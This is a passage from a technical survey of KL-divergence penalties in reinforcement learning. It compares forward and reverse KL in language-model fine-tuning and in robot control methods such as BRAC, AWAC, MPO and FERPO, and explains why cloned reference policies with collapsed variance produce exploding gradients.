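Under a reverse penalty, the best possible policy is proportional to π0 exp(reward/β), the tilted target. Forward KL gives a formula too. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero yields

π(a) = β π0(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The practical difference lies in the constants. For a language model, nobody can sum over all possible answers to find either one. The constant in the tilted target is a common factor, so it cancels whenever one compares two answers to the same prompt. λ sits inside the formula and does not cancel.

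*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on the reverse formula. Its objective has two reverse penalties, one with weight α towards the initial model π0 and one with weight 1 − α towards πt, the version of the learner that generated the current batch. Because logarithms add, the two are equivalent to a single reverse penalty towards a blend of the models, proportional to π0^α πt^(1−α). The optimum is this blend multiplied by exp(A/β), where A is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the average for its prompt.

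The method, DAR, samples answers from πt and trains on them with a cloning loss, giving each answer the weight

(π0/πt)^α exp(A/β)

with a ceiling of 20. This step minimises the forward KL from the optimum to the learner, even though both penalties in the objective are reverse. On one summarisation and two dialogue tasks, an AI judge preferred DAR's answers to the initial model's 92.4% of the time on average, against 85.2% for GRPO. When He and colleagues trained on the same objective with ordinary policy gradients, the reward collapsed partway through.

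The formula is therefore useful in practice, but these results are only weak evidence about the effect of the penalty's direction. He et al. could not build a version of DAR with one forward penalty for comparison, because the derivation requires both penalties to be reverse.

### Experiments that tried both directions

Yao and colleagues and He and colleagues each trained language models with both directions, and so did Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. The three experiments held the learner near different things:

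| Study | Anchor | Model and task | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The fixed starting model | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Reverse |
| He and colleagues | The previous version of the learner | Qwen2-7B, helpful dialogue | Reverse |
| Huang and colleagues | A filtered copy of the current policy | Qwen3-14B-Base, mathematics | Forward |

Only the first of these tests the penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, starts from GRPO and lowers each token's training signal by β times the divergence accumulated from that token to the end of the answer, so an early token is also penalized for the divergence it leads to later. They report that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, and suggest that forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for mathematics.

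Their detailed scores are less uniform. They count a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct. With the same type of estimator in both directions, reverse KL averaged 52.4% over six benchmarks and forward KL averaged 47.8%. Forward KL scored higher on one benchmark, AIME25, by 18.9% to 11.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. When they subtracted a rough average from the penalty to reduce its bias towards one sign, the gap narrowed, with averages of 47.9% for reverse KL and 46.4% for forward KL. Forward KL then scored higher on MATH500, by 75.2% to 68.3%, and lower on AIME25. Some of the difference may also arise because forward KL is hard to estimate on the learner's samples.

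A plausible reason reverse KL does better here is that the starting model answers many problems wrongly, and forward KL penalizes the learner for making those wrong answers less likely. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 57% of the time, which is its average on MATH500. By the event bound, a learner that solves it 99% of the time has a reverse KL of at least 0.51 nats and a forward KL of at least 1.30 nats.

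He and colleagues compared two variants that differed only in the direction of the penalty towards the previous version of the learner. Both kept a reverse penalty towards the initial model. Across three runs of each, the forward variant learned more steadily but ended with a lower reward, which they attribute to the learner staying too close to the previous policy's behaviour.

Their implementation may also have disadvantaged forward KL. It adds each divergence term to the reward, which gives the right gradient for reverse KL. According to the general gradient formula of Yao and colleagues, doing the same with forward KL omits the part of the gradient that raises the probability of actions the learner has started to take less often.

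Huang and colleagues found that GRPO training gradually eliminates low-probability uses of useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which models often use to begin a new line of reasoning. They wanted to protect these uses, but a general bonus for randomness made things worse because it also encouraged irrelevant words.

Their anchor is therefore a cleaned-up copy of the learner. At each position, they remove every token whose probability is below 2% of the most likely token's, then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The penalty applies only when the sampled token is among the least probable 1% in the batch, has passed the filter, and belongs to an answer that scored below its group's average. The full method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 57.5% for the next best method. Forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL when each was used in this method. Huang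 and colleagues explain that reverse KL makes the learner match a crude target too strictly, whereas forward KL penalizes the learner only for dropping something the target contains.

The event bound suggests a more specific explanation. The reverse KL is infinite from the start because the learner gives some probability to the removed tokens and the anchor gives them exactly zero. Software can avoid the infinity only by replacing the zeros with a small number, and the strength of the penalty then depends on that number. The forward KL is finite. In the runs that compared the directions, the anchor was a filtered copy of the learner at that same moment, so the forward KL equals −log(1 − m), where m is the total probability the learner gives the removed tokens. If m is 3%, the penalty is about 0.03 nats, and reducing it moves a little probability from the removed tokens to the others.

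These results are compatible because the anchors serve different purposes. A starting model has many behaviours that training should eliminate, so a penalty for dropping them hinders training. The tokens left in the filtered copy are mostly worth keeping, but a rough rule determines which tokens get zero probability, and the learner should not have to follow that rule exactly. The evidence for either direction is still limited, because each anchor was tested in only one experiment, with different models and tasks.

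### What reverse KL leaves unpunished

Reverse KL does little to stop the learner from dropping things the reference policy does. Setting p = 0 in the event bound gives −log(1 − q), and the learner can achieve this minimum by scaling up everything else in proportion. Suppose the event is that the model asks for confirmation before deleting a file. The cost of never asking again depends on how often the reference asked in that situation:

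| How often the reference asks | Reverse KL of never asking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 nats |
| 10% | 0.11 nats |
| 50% | 0.69 nats |
| 99% | 4.61 nats |

The forward KL is infinite in every row. Reverse KL discourages the policy from dropping a precaution that the reference almost always takes, because the reference rarely skips it. It does little to preserve a precaution that the reference takes only occasionally. At β = 0.1, dropping one that appears in 10% of cases incurs a penalty of about 0.01 units of reward, so even a slight gain in speed or score can outweigh it.

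Li and colleagues also measured this case. When the reference had two modes and the changed policy kept only one, the forward KL was 8.31 nats and the reverse KL was 0.689 nats, about the same as in the driving example. The reward does not make up for reverse KL's small penalty for losing a mode. Li and colleagues point out in their work on image generators that standard methods reinforce an output according to its reward alone, whatever its current probability, so nothing in the training signal directly discourages the loss of a mode. They use forward KL partly to preserve diversity.

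Forward KL has the opposite weakness, because adding a new behaviour with weight ε raises it by at most −log(1 − ε), however strange the behaviour is. Li and colleagues therefore recommend forward KL for monitoring which behaviours a model has lost and reverse KL for monitoring which new ones have appeared. A developer can track both during training, whichever one the objective penalises.

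## The KL between Gaussian policies and its place in actor-critic training

When the learner and the reference policy are both Gaussian, as they often are in robotics, the KL divergence between them has an exact formula, so the trainer can compute the penalty from their means and variances instead of estimating it from sampled actions. The formula also shows how much the penalty depends on the reference policy's variance.

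### The formula in one dimension

Take one state and one action dimension, such as the torque of a single motor. The learner is N(μ, σ²) and the reference policy is N(μ0, σ0²). At an action a, the log-ratio is

log [π(a)/π0(a)] = log(σ0/σ) − (a − μ)²/(2σ²) + (a − μ0)²/(2σ0²)

Reverse KL is the average of this over the learner's actions. The average of (a − μ)² is σ², so the second term becomes −1/2. The average of (a − μ0)² is the learner's variance plus the squared gap between the means. This gives

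KL(π || π0) = log(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²)/(2σ0²) − 1/2

Exchanging the two policies gives the forward version:

KL(π0 || π) = log(σ/σ0) + (σ0² + (μ − μ0)²)/(2σ²) − 1/2

Reverse KL therefore measures the gap between the means in units of the reference policy's standard deviation, and forward KL measures it in units of the learner's. (Rudner and colleagues write the reverse formula without the −1/2. The gradients are the same, but two identical policies then come out half a nat apart.)

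| | Gradient in μ | Gradient in σ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (μ − μ0)/σ0² | σ/σ0² − 1/σ |
| Forward KL | (μ − μ0)/σ² | 1/σ − (σ0² + (μ − μ0)²)/σ³ |

For fixed means, reverse KL is minimized at σ = σ0, however far apart the means are. Forward KL is minimized at σ² = σ0² + (μ − μ0)², so a learner whose mean differs from the reference mean widens its policy until it covers the reference policy's actions.

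Suppose the means are 0.3 apart and the learner's standard deviation is 0.1:

| σ0 | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse gradient in μ | Forward gradient in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.03 | 53.9 | 5.2 | 333 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 497 | 6.3 | 3,000 | 30 |

In the last row, the means are 30 reference standard deviations apart, which accounts for 450 nats of the reverse KL. The other 47 come from the learner being ten times as wide as the reference, and would remain even if the means were equal. Forward KL hardly changes between the last three rows. Gradient descent on reverse KL narrows the learner there, while descent on forward KL widens it. Small values of σ0 are a practical concern because a cloned policy's variance can collapse in states far from the demonstrations.

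### Several action dimensions

Most robot policies treat the action dimensions as independent, which makes the covariance matrix diagonal. The KL divergence is then the sum of the one-dimensional divergences. If a policy controls 28 joints, has the same variances as the reference, and has each mean one standard deviation away from the reference mean, the total is 28 × 0.5 = 14 nats. A coefficient β that suits a two-joint arm may therefore be far too large for a 28-joint hand.

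With full covariance matrices Σ and Σ0 in d dimensions, the formula is

KL(π || π0) = ½ [ log(det Σ0 / det Σ) + tr(Σ0⁻¹Σ) + (μ − μ0)ᵀ Σ0⁻¹ (μ − μ0) − d ]

Here det is the determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. As before, swapping the two policies gives forward KL. The gradient of reverse KL is Σ0⁻¹(μ − μ0) with respect to the mean and ½(Σ0⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹) with respect to the covariance.

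The full-covariance formula matters when the demonstrator moves joints together. Suppose two joints have a correlation of 0.9 under the reference, and the learner has the same covariance. Shifting both means by one standard deviation in the same direction gives a KL of 0.53 nats. Shifting them in opposite directions gives 10 nats, because the demonstrator almost never moves the joints that way. If both policies had diagonal covariances with the same variances, the KL would be 1 nat in either case.

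### One training step

An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q(s, a), predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the KL-regularised version that Rudner and colleagues describe, a single update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer, a store of earlier experience.
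2. Compute the value of each next state with the modified Bellman equation, V(s′) = E[Q̄(s′, a′)] − β KL(π(·|s′) || π0(·|s′)). The average is over the learner's actions a′, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target steady.
3. Train the critic to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))².
4. Train the actor to reduce β KL(π(·|s) || π0(·|s)) − E[Q(s, a)], where a is now a fresh action from the learner.

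Q(s, a) leaves out the penalty in s, which depends on the learner's whole distribution in that state and not on the action taken. Penalties in later states reach Q through V(s′). Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, β is 0.1 and the average of Q̄ in the next state is 10. The critic's target is then 10.45 if the divergence in that next state is 4.5 nats, and −38.3 if it is 497 nats.

Step 4 needs the gradient of an average over actions that themselves depend on the policy. The usual solution is reparameterisation: write a = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so that the trainer can differentiate Q through the action. The actor's gradients are then

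in μ: β(μ − μ0)/σ0² − E[∂Q/∂a]

in σ: β(σ/σ0² − 1/σ) − E[ε ∂Q/∂a]

The closed form gives the first term of each gradient and the KL in step 2, so only the terms with Q require sampled actions.

Without the closed form, the trainer would estimate the KL as log π(a) − log π0(a) at a sampled action. When both standard deviations are 0.1 and the gap is 0.3, this estimate equals 4.5 + 3ε, so about one sample in 15 is negative. At σ0 = 0.01, the estimate has a mean of 497 nats and a standard deviation of 308. The sampled gradient in μ uses a − μ0 in place of μ − μ0, so it has a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The closed form removes this noise but leaves the large mean unchanged.

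### Squashing, clipping and variance limits

A Gaussian policy can sample actions outside a motor's limits. A common solution is to draw u from a Gaussian and send the motor a = tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. The density of a is the Gaussian density of u divided by 1 − a². If both policies apply the same tanh, that divisor cancels in the log-ratio, so the KL between the squashed policies equals the KL between the Gaussians. The same holds for any invertible function that the two policies share.

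The divisor does not cancel if the learner squashes its actions and the reference is an ordinary Gaussian over a. Nor does it cancel if the reference is uniform over the allowed actions, because the entropy of a squashed Gaussian has no such simple formula. In both cases the trainer has to estimate the KL from sampled actions and include the divisor.

Even an exact KL may be a poor measure of how much two policies differ in their physical effects. Suppose the learner's mean before squashing is 4 and the reference policy's is 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is 50 nats, but the means correspond to nearly identical actions, 0.9993 and 0.9951.

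Clipping, which replaces any action above 1 with exactly 1, is not invertible. If the Gaussians have means 1.5 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.1, the executed action is almost always 1 under both policies, yet the Gaussian formula gives a KL of 12.5 nats. By the data-processing inequality, clipping both policies cannot increase the KL, so the formula gives an upper bound on the KL between executed actions.

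Implementations also tend to limit the standard deviations. A floor on σ0 limits how much any given gap between the means can add to the divergence. A floor on σ alone can create a penalty that training cannot remove. For example, if the learner's standard deviation cannot go below 0.1 and the reference's is 0.01, the divergence is at least 47 nats.

### A case with an exact solution

Suppose the critic is quadratic, Q(a) = −k(a − a*)²/2, where a* is the best action and k sets how quickly value falls away from it. Its average under the learner is −k[(μ − a*)² + σ²]/2. Setting the actor's two gradients to zero gives

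1/σ² = 1/σ0² + k/β

μ = (μ0/σ0² + a* k/β) / (1/σ0² + k/β)

The optimum is a Gaussian whose precision, the inverse of its variance, is the reference policy's precision plus k/β. Its mean is the average of μ0 and a*, weighted by those two precisions. For k/β = 100 and a* at a distance of 0.3 from μ0:

| σ0 | How far the mean moves towards a* | Learner's σ | Reverse KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
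| 0.3 | 90% | 0.095 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.071 | 1.22 |
| 0.03 | 8% | 0.029 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The divergence is smallest in the last row, where the penalty restricts the learner most. A low KL in a training log can therefore mean either that the learned policy would be close to the reference even without the penalty, or that the penalty is keeping it there.

Retuning β doesn't solve this when σ0 varies between states. Getting the learner halfway to a* at σ0 = 0.01 takes a β one hundred times smaller. With that β, the learner moves 99% of the way in a state where σ0 is 0.1, so the reference has almost no influence there.

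### Explicit penalties: BRAC

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduced BRAC, a framework for comparing ways of keeping a learned policy close to the behaviour in a dataset. Its KL version fits a reference policy to the data by behaviour cloning and penalises the learned policy's KL divergence from it. With a value penalty, this term enters both the critic's target and the actor's loss, as in the training step above. With policy regularisation, it enters only the actor's loss, so the critic's values don't account for divergence in later states.

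Wu and colleagues recorded five datasets of a million steps for each of four simulated robots, using a partly trained policy with different kinds of noise. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. None of the four divergence penalties was consistently best. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise led to more varied states rather than more varied actions within a state, in which case the choice of divergence would have little effect.

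BRAC came last in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, perhaps partly because of tuning. Wu and colleagues searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths for each variant and picked the best by running the policies in the real environment, which a purely offline learner cannot do. When they reused settings tuned for another divergence, KL wrongly appeared worse.

They also evaluated a different policy from the one they trained. At test time they drew ten actions from the learner and executed the one with the highest Q. If no two actions have the same Q, the executed policy's KL divergence from the learner is log 10 − 9/10 ≈ 1.4 nats, which the penalty does not include.

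BRAC estimates the KL from samples. *BRAC+* (2021) replaces the estimate with an analytical upper bound to reduce its variance. It reports scores 40–87% above earlier methods of this kind, but it also changes how the critic learns, so the gain may not come from the bound. Bounds of this type are useful when the reference is a mixture, for which no exact formula exists. If component k has weight w, the mixture's density is at least w times that component's density, so

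KL(π || π0) ≤ KL(π || component k) − log w

In the driving example, a learner that matches one of two equal modes gets a bound of log 2, which is almost exactly its true divergence.

### Fitting a target by weighted cloning

With the critic fixed, the actor's loss in each state equals β KL(π || π*) plus a constant, where the tilted target π* is proportional to π0 exp(Q/β). BRAC with a KL penalty therefore fits the learner to π* with reverse KL. One can instead fit the learner to the same target with forward KL, as DAR does for language models.

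Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, do this to avoid training a clone. The forward fit maximises the average of log π(a|s) over actions from π*. Actions from the replay buffer can stand in for those, with weights that correct for the difference, so the actor maximises

E[ exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a|s) ]

over recorded state-action pairs. A is the advantage, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. At β = 0.3, a recorded action with an advantage of 1 counts 28 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. The update is behaviour cloning with weights, and it never needs the density of the reference policy.

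That helps when training continues in the environment. The buffer then fills with actions from many versions of the learner. Nair and colleagues found that clones fitted to this buffer became less accurate, and that methods relying on them improved slowly. They tested AWAC on a simulated five-fingered hand, starting from 25 human demonstrations and 500 further recordings from a clone. It learned to rotate a pen in the equivalent of 20 minutes of interaction. It also learned to open a door and move a ball, which most other methods could not do in the time allowed.

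On easier walking tasks, AWAC's advantage was smaller, and BRAC matched it on one. Rudner and colleagues later found that an explicit penalty can outperform AWAC if the reference policy's variance is well calibrated. So the weakness that Nair and colleagues identified comes from the cloned reference policy, and a better reference can fix it.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) had already combined both directions of the KL in its algorithm, MPO. The reference is the previous version of the learner, πᵢ, so the penalty is a trust region rather than an anchor to demonstrations. Each iteration forms a target proportional to πᵢ exp(Q/β) and fits the learner to it by weighted maximum likelihood. During the fit, a limit on KL(πᵢ || π) prevents overfitting to the sampled actions.

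MPO does not fix β by hand. The designer chooses a limit ε on the average KL between target and reference, and the algorithm finds β by minimising

βε + β E[ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/β)] ]

The inner average is over actions from πᵢ and the outer average is over states. In the quadratic example with σ0 = 0.1, a limit of 0.1 nats gives k/β ≈ 17, and the target's mean moves 15% of the way to a*. With a fixed reference, the mean would stay there. In MPO, the fitted policy becomes the next reference, and ten iterations at the same k/β would move the mean 63% of the way.

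Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that the forward fit makes the learner's entropy less likely to collapse. They also tested a version that optimises a parametric policy directly, without the separate fit. It learned more slowly, which they attribute to the tighter KL limit it needed, but its final performance was only slightly worse.

Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, apply the same approach to learning from fresh experience. Their reference is the policy that generated the latest batch, πroll, and they add an entropy bonus with weight τ. The target is proportional to

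πroll^(β/(τ+β)) exp(Q/(τ+β))

The algorithm draws several actions per state from πroll and weights each in proportion to exp[(Q − τ log πroll)/(τ+β)], with the weights normalized to sum to 1 in each state. It then trains the policy on these actions by weighted behavior cloning. If a few actions have most of the weight, the algorithm raises β, which evens out the weights and keeps the target closer to πroll.

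A forward fit uses only the critic's values, while an explicit penalty with reparameterised actions also uses the critic's slope, ∂Q/∂a. A critic can predict returns well and still have inaccurate slopes. Sanokowski and colleagues illustrate another difference with a cost function that has two minima, the right one slightly lower. A Gaussian learner starts with mean −0.6 and standard deviation 0.4. Following the slope moves it left, to the nearer but worse minimum, while an exact forward fit moves it right.

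The forward fit is less reliable with sampled actions, however, because it can find a distant mode only if some samples fall near it. The learner rarely tried actions near the better point, so even with 1,024 actions per batch, only 26% of batches gave the rightward direction. Drawing the samples from a Gaussian twice as wide raised the figure to 99%.

Sanokowski and colleagues compared FERPO with REPPO, which follows the critic's gradient, using the same network architectures, and found similar benchmark results. FERPO's average return over 22 control tasks was 898 against REPPO's 891, and its success rate on eight manipulation tasks was 95.7% against 95.5%. On four humanoid walking tasks it scored lower, at 33.2 against 34.6. The methods differ in more than the direction of the fit, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of direction alone.

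| Method | Reference policy | KL in the penalty | KL in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAC (KL version) | Clone of the recordings | Reverse | Reverse |
| AWAC | Whatever filled the replay buffer | Reverse | Forward |
| MPO | Previous version of the learner | Reverse | Forward |
| FERPO | Policy that generated the latest batch | Reverse, plus entropy | Forward |

### Does the direction of the fit matter?

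Both fits have the same solution when the learner can represent the target exactly, as a Gaussian learner can in the quadratic example. In practice, though, each update only partly reduces the divergence, and Chan and colleagues show in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* that the consequences of a partial reduction depend on the direction of the KL.

Their target is proportional to exp(Q/τ), with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. They prove that, with an exact critic, a new policy has a higher entropy-regularised return than the old one exactly when it has a lower reverse KL to that target, averaged over the states the new policy visits. With an approximate critic, the reduction in KL must also outweigh the critic's errors. The result also applies to a KL penalty, because adding β log π0(a) to the reward turns the penalised objective into an entropy-regularised one.

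Reducing forward KL offers no such guarantee, and a one-step example with two actions shows why. Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and let τ be 1, so that the target is (0.73, 0.27):

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reward plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: (0.999999, 0.000001) | 3.13 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| New: (0.1, 0.9) | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The new policy usually takes the bad action, but its forward KL is much lower because the old policy almost never took that action, which has a probability of 27% under the target. Reverse KL rises by 0.57 nats, exactly as much as the objective falls.

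Chan and colleagues also give conditions under which a large enough reduction in forward KL guarantees improvement. In their numerical tests, the required reduction was often close to the largest possible. The counterexample depends on a nearly deterministic old policy and a large change in the wrong direction, so it may rarely arise in practice. That would be consistent with the minimal differences in their benchmark runs.

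Classifications of these algorithms can be confusing because some refer to the penalty and others to the fitting step. For example, *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* lists MPO under reverse KL, while Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe their fitting step as forward KL.

### Policies without a closed form: diffusion and flow

A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small denoising steps, while a flow policy moves the noise along a learned velocity field. Neither outputs a mean and variance for the final action, so the Gaussian KL formula does not apply. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue et al., 2024) sorts the replacements by whether they fit the policy with forward or reverse KL.

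The forward fit does not require computing the policy's density. Diffusion and flow models normally learn from a matching loss, which measures how well the network predicts the denoising direction or velocity for a recorded action. GMPO multiplies that loss by exp(A/β), as AWAC does with the cloning loss. It also avoids pretraining a separate model of the recorded behaviour.

The reverse fit needs log π(a) − log π0(a) at the learner's own actions. For a flow, the trainer can calculate each log-density by following the action back to its starting noise x:

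log π(a) = log N(x) − ∫ div v dt

Here N(x) is the density of the noise, and div v, the divergence of the velocity field, is the rate at which nearby paths spread apart. GMPG, the second method of Zhang and colleagues, trains on this log-ratio together with Q. It needs a pretrained model of the recorded behaviour and has to differentiate through the whole process that generates an action. Both methods did well on standard offline datasets, and Zhang and colleagues found GMPG especially effective when the recorded behaviour was poor.

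Other methods avoid calculating the density. Diffusion-QL, for example, adds the standard diffusion training loss on recorded actions to the Q objective. This loss is a form of behavior cloning, so it acts more like a forward KL penalty, although Zhang and colleagues group Diffusion-QL with the reverse KL methods.

Like *Don't Trade Off Safety*, SRPO keeps a Gaussian learner and uses a diffusion model only as the reference. The actor's gradient depends on π0 only through the slope of log π0 with respect to the action. A diffusion model estimates this slope directly, and for a Gaussian reference it is −(a − μ0)/σ0². A Gaussian learner generates actions faster than a diffusion policy, though it can represent only one mode.

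Many diffusion policies add Gaussian noise to a predicted mean at each denoising step, so the Gaussian formula also applies to each step. If the learner and the reference start from the same noise distribution, the KL between their full denoising paths is the sum of the Gaussian divergences at each step, averaged over the learner's paths. By the data-processing inequality, this sum is at least as large as the KL between the final actions. For example, ten steps whose means each differ by one standard deviation add up to 5 nats, while the final actions may differ by much less. This method fails for a deterministic flow because its steps have no variance, so any difference in velocity makes the sum infinite.

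Sanokowski and colleagues propose a similar decomposition as future work for FERPO. They would treat each denoising step as an action in a longer decision process and apply the forward KL fit to each step. In their published experiments, FERPO's policies are Gaussian.

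## Exploding gradients when the cloned policy's variance is too small

Reverse KL measures the gap between the means in units of the reference policy's standard deviation, so the penalty works well only if that standard deviation is large in states where the reference is unreliable. Rudner et al. (NeurIPS 2021) found that neural networks trained by behaviour cloning tend to have the smallest variance far from the demonstrations, which makes the penalty strongest where the clone's predictions are worst.

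### How a clone becomes overconfident

The usual clone is a network that takes a state and outputs a mean μ0 and a variance σ0². Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average over the recorded actions of

log σ0 + (a − μ0)²/(2σ0²)

For a given mean, the best variance in a state is the average squared difference between the demonstrator's actions and that mean. If they typically differ by 0.1, the fitted σ0 is about 0.1.

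The cloned policy's variance describes how much the demonstrator's actions vary (aleatoric uncertainty). A good penalty also needs to account for uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do in states missing from the demonstrations (epistemic uncertainty). The cloning loss has no term for these states, so training doesn't keep the variance high there.

Rudner and colleagues examined a simulated task in which a five-fingered hand opens a door. They plotted the cloned policy's variance over the two directions in which the task's states, each made up of 39 numbers, vary most. The variance was fairly small along the demonstrated trajectories and fell to nearly zero away from them. Across five training runs, the variance away from the demonstrations kept shrinking as cloning continued. They attribute this to the network using its limited capacity to fit the demonstrations. Sharing the same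 weights across all states may also contribute, since lowering the variance on the demonstrations then tends to lower it elsewhere.

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) describe the behaviour of ordinary networks away from the data as undefined, and find that their actions are typically at the limits of the allowed range. A reference policy with its mean at one of these limits and a small variance would penalise the learner for any other action, such as running a motor at less than full power.

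### Proposition 1

Rudner and colleagues write each sampled action as a = f(ε; s), a general form of the reparameterisation μ + σε in which f depends on the learner's weights φ. Their Proposition 1 gives the gradient of the actor's loss, estimated from one such action:

[β ∇ₐ log π(a|s) − β ∇ₐ log π0(a|s) − ∇ₐ Q(s, a)] ∇φ f(ε; s) + β ∇φ log π(a|s)

Here ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action and ∇φ the slope with respect to the weights. Since training moves against this gradient, the terms have the following effects:

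- ∇ₐ log π(a|s) pushes sampled actions away from the learner's own mean, which keeps its behaviour varied.
- −∇ₐ log π0(a|s) equals (a − μ0)/σ0² for a Gaussian reference, and pulls the action towards the reference mean.
- ∇ₐ Q(s, a) moves the action towards a higher predicted return.
- ∇φ f(ε; s) converts these pushes on the action into changes to the weights.
- ∇φ log π(a|s) is the direct effect of the weights on the log-density of a fixed action. It averages to zero over the learner's actions.

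According to the proposition, the reference term grows in proportion to 1/σ0² when the distance between a and μ0 is fixed. The whole gradient therefore grows without limit as σ0² approaches zero, unless ∇φ f is zero.

Suppose β is 0.1, the action is 0.3 from the reference mean μ0, and Q rises with a slope of 5 away from μ0. With σ0 at 0.1, the penalty's gradient towards μ0 is 3, which is smaller than the critic's slope, so the learner still moves away from μ0. With σ0 at 0.01, the penalty's gradient is 300, and the learner moves towards μ0 almost regardless of the reward.

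A learner can avoid the large gradient by matching the reference mean, but that mean may be a bad action in an unfamiliar state. Staying a fixed number of reference standard deviations from the mean does not help much either. At three standard deviations, the gradient is 3β/σ0, which grows without bound as σ0 approaches zero.

Rudner and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so an exploding gradient need not produce an exploding step. The more likely harm is that the critic's contribution becomes negligible and a few unfamiliar states outweigh the rest of the batch. The critic has a similar problem because the penalty is part of its training target, and Rudner and colleagues found that its gradients grew too.

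### Shrinking the variance on purpose

To test the proposition, Rudner and colleagues took a reference mean that achieved 60% of the optimal performance and gave it the same variance in every state. They then trained learners against it on three simulated locomotion tasks, using three values of the variance. For an action 0.3 from the reference mean, the formulas give:

| Reference variance | Standard deviation | Pull towards the mean, divided by β | KL due to the gap (nats) |
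|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.07 | 60 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 300 | 45 |

In the experiments, lower variances in the cloned policy led to much larger KL values and policy gradients. Training became unstable, and returns either collapsed or rose less. Variances below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

This experiment confirms that the size of the variance matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the variance collapsing in unfamiliar states. When the variance is the same everywhere, dividing it by ten strengthens the pull on the mean exactly as much as multiplying β by ten. A smaller β would cancel the stronger pull, but it would also give the learner less incentive to keep its actions varied. As in the quadratic example, retuning β does not help when the variance differs between states.

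### Why simple repairs fall short

Setting a minimum for the reference policy's variance prevents overflow, but it does not make the reference less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. With a minimum of 0.01, a poor reference mean that is 0.3 away from the learner's mean can still produce a gradient of size 30β. Raising the minimum to 1 reduces this to 0.3β, but it also weakens the gradient near the demonstrations, where the designer wants the learner to follow the expert.

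All the references that Rudner and colleagues trained by maximum likelihood, including the ensembles, already had a variance floor of about 0.01, which was also the largest variance in the experiment above. Their poor results therefore came from a finite but misdirected penalty, and exploding gradients are only the extreme form of the problem.

An entropy bonus favours a wider distribution for the clone, and BRAC adds one in practice. However, the bonus applies only in recorded states. If its weight is c, the best variance in such a state is the average squared error divided by 1 − c, so the largest weight that Rudner and colleagues plotted, 0.01, would raise the variance by only about 1%. The bonus partly reduced the collapse in variance, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them, with isolated patches of high variance elsewhere. Penalising large network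 weights did not correct this pattern either, and a strong penalty made the clone fit the variance in the data poorly.

An ensemble combines several trained clones. Its variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members each have a variance of 0.01 and predict 0.2 and 0.4, the total is 0.02. If both predict 0.3, it stays at 0.01, even if both are wrong. Combining clones therefore adds variance only where their mean predictions differ. Rudner and colleagues tested ensembles of up to ten networks and still found regions away from the data where the variance collapsed.

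*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports a related difficulty with images. In the method it studies, the learner gets a negative reward whenever the disagreement among an ensemble of clones exceeds a threshold, set by its usual level on the expert's data. For learners whose actions follow a beta distribution, which has a bounded range, the disagreement often stayed below this threshold. The reward was then positive almost everywhere and gave little guidance. The ensemble may have failed to detect unfamiliar states, or the learners may have stayed close to familiar ones.

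Dropout networks estimate uncertainty by switching off random units and measuring how much the prediction changes. As with ensembles, the predictions may all agree on a wrong action.

Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution helps a little. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and the slope of its log-density is 1/b at any distance from the mean, where b is its scale. At a distance of 0.3, a Gaussian with σ0 = 0.01 gives a slope of 3,000, while a Laplace distribution with b = 0.01 gives 100. The slope still grows without limit as b shrinks, and a cloned network's b also shrinks in states away from the data. In tests on Ant, a four-legged walking task, a Laplace reference did slightly better than Soft Actor-Critic without demonstrations. The learner acquired no useful behaviour on door opening or on rotating a pen in the hand.

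### A Gaussian process as the reference

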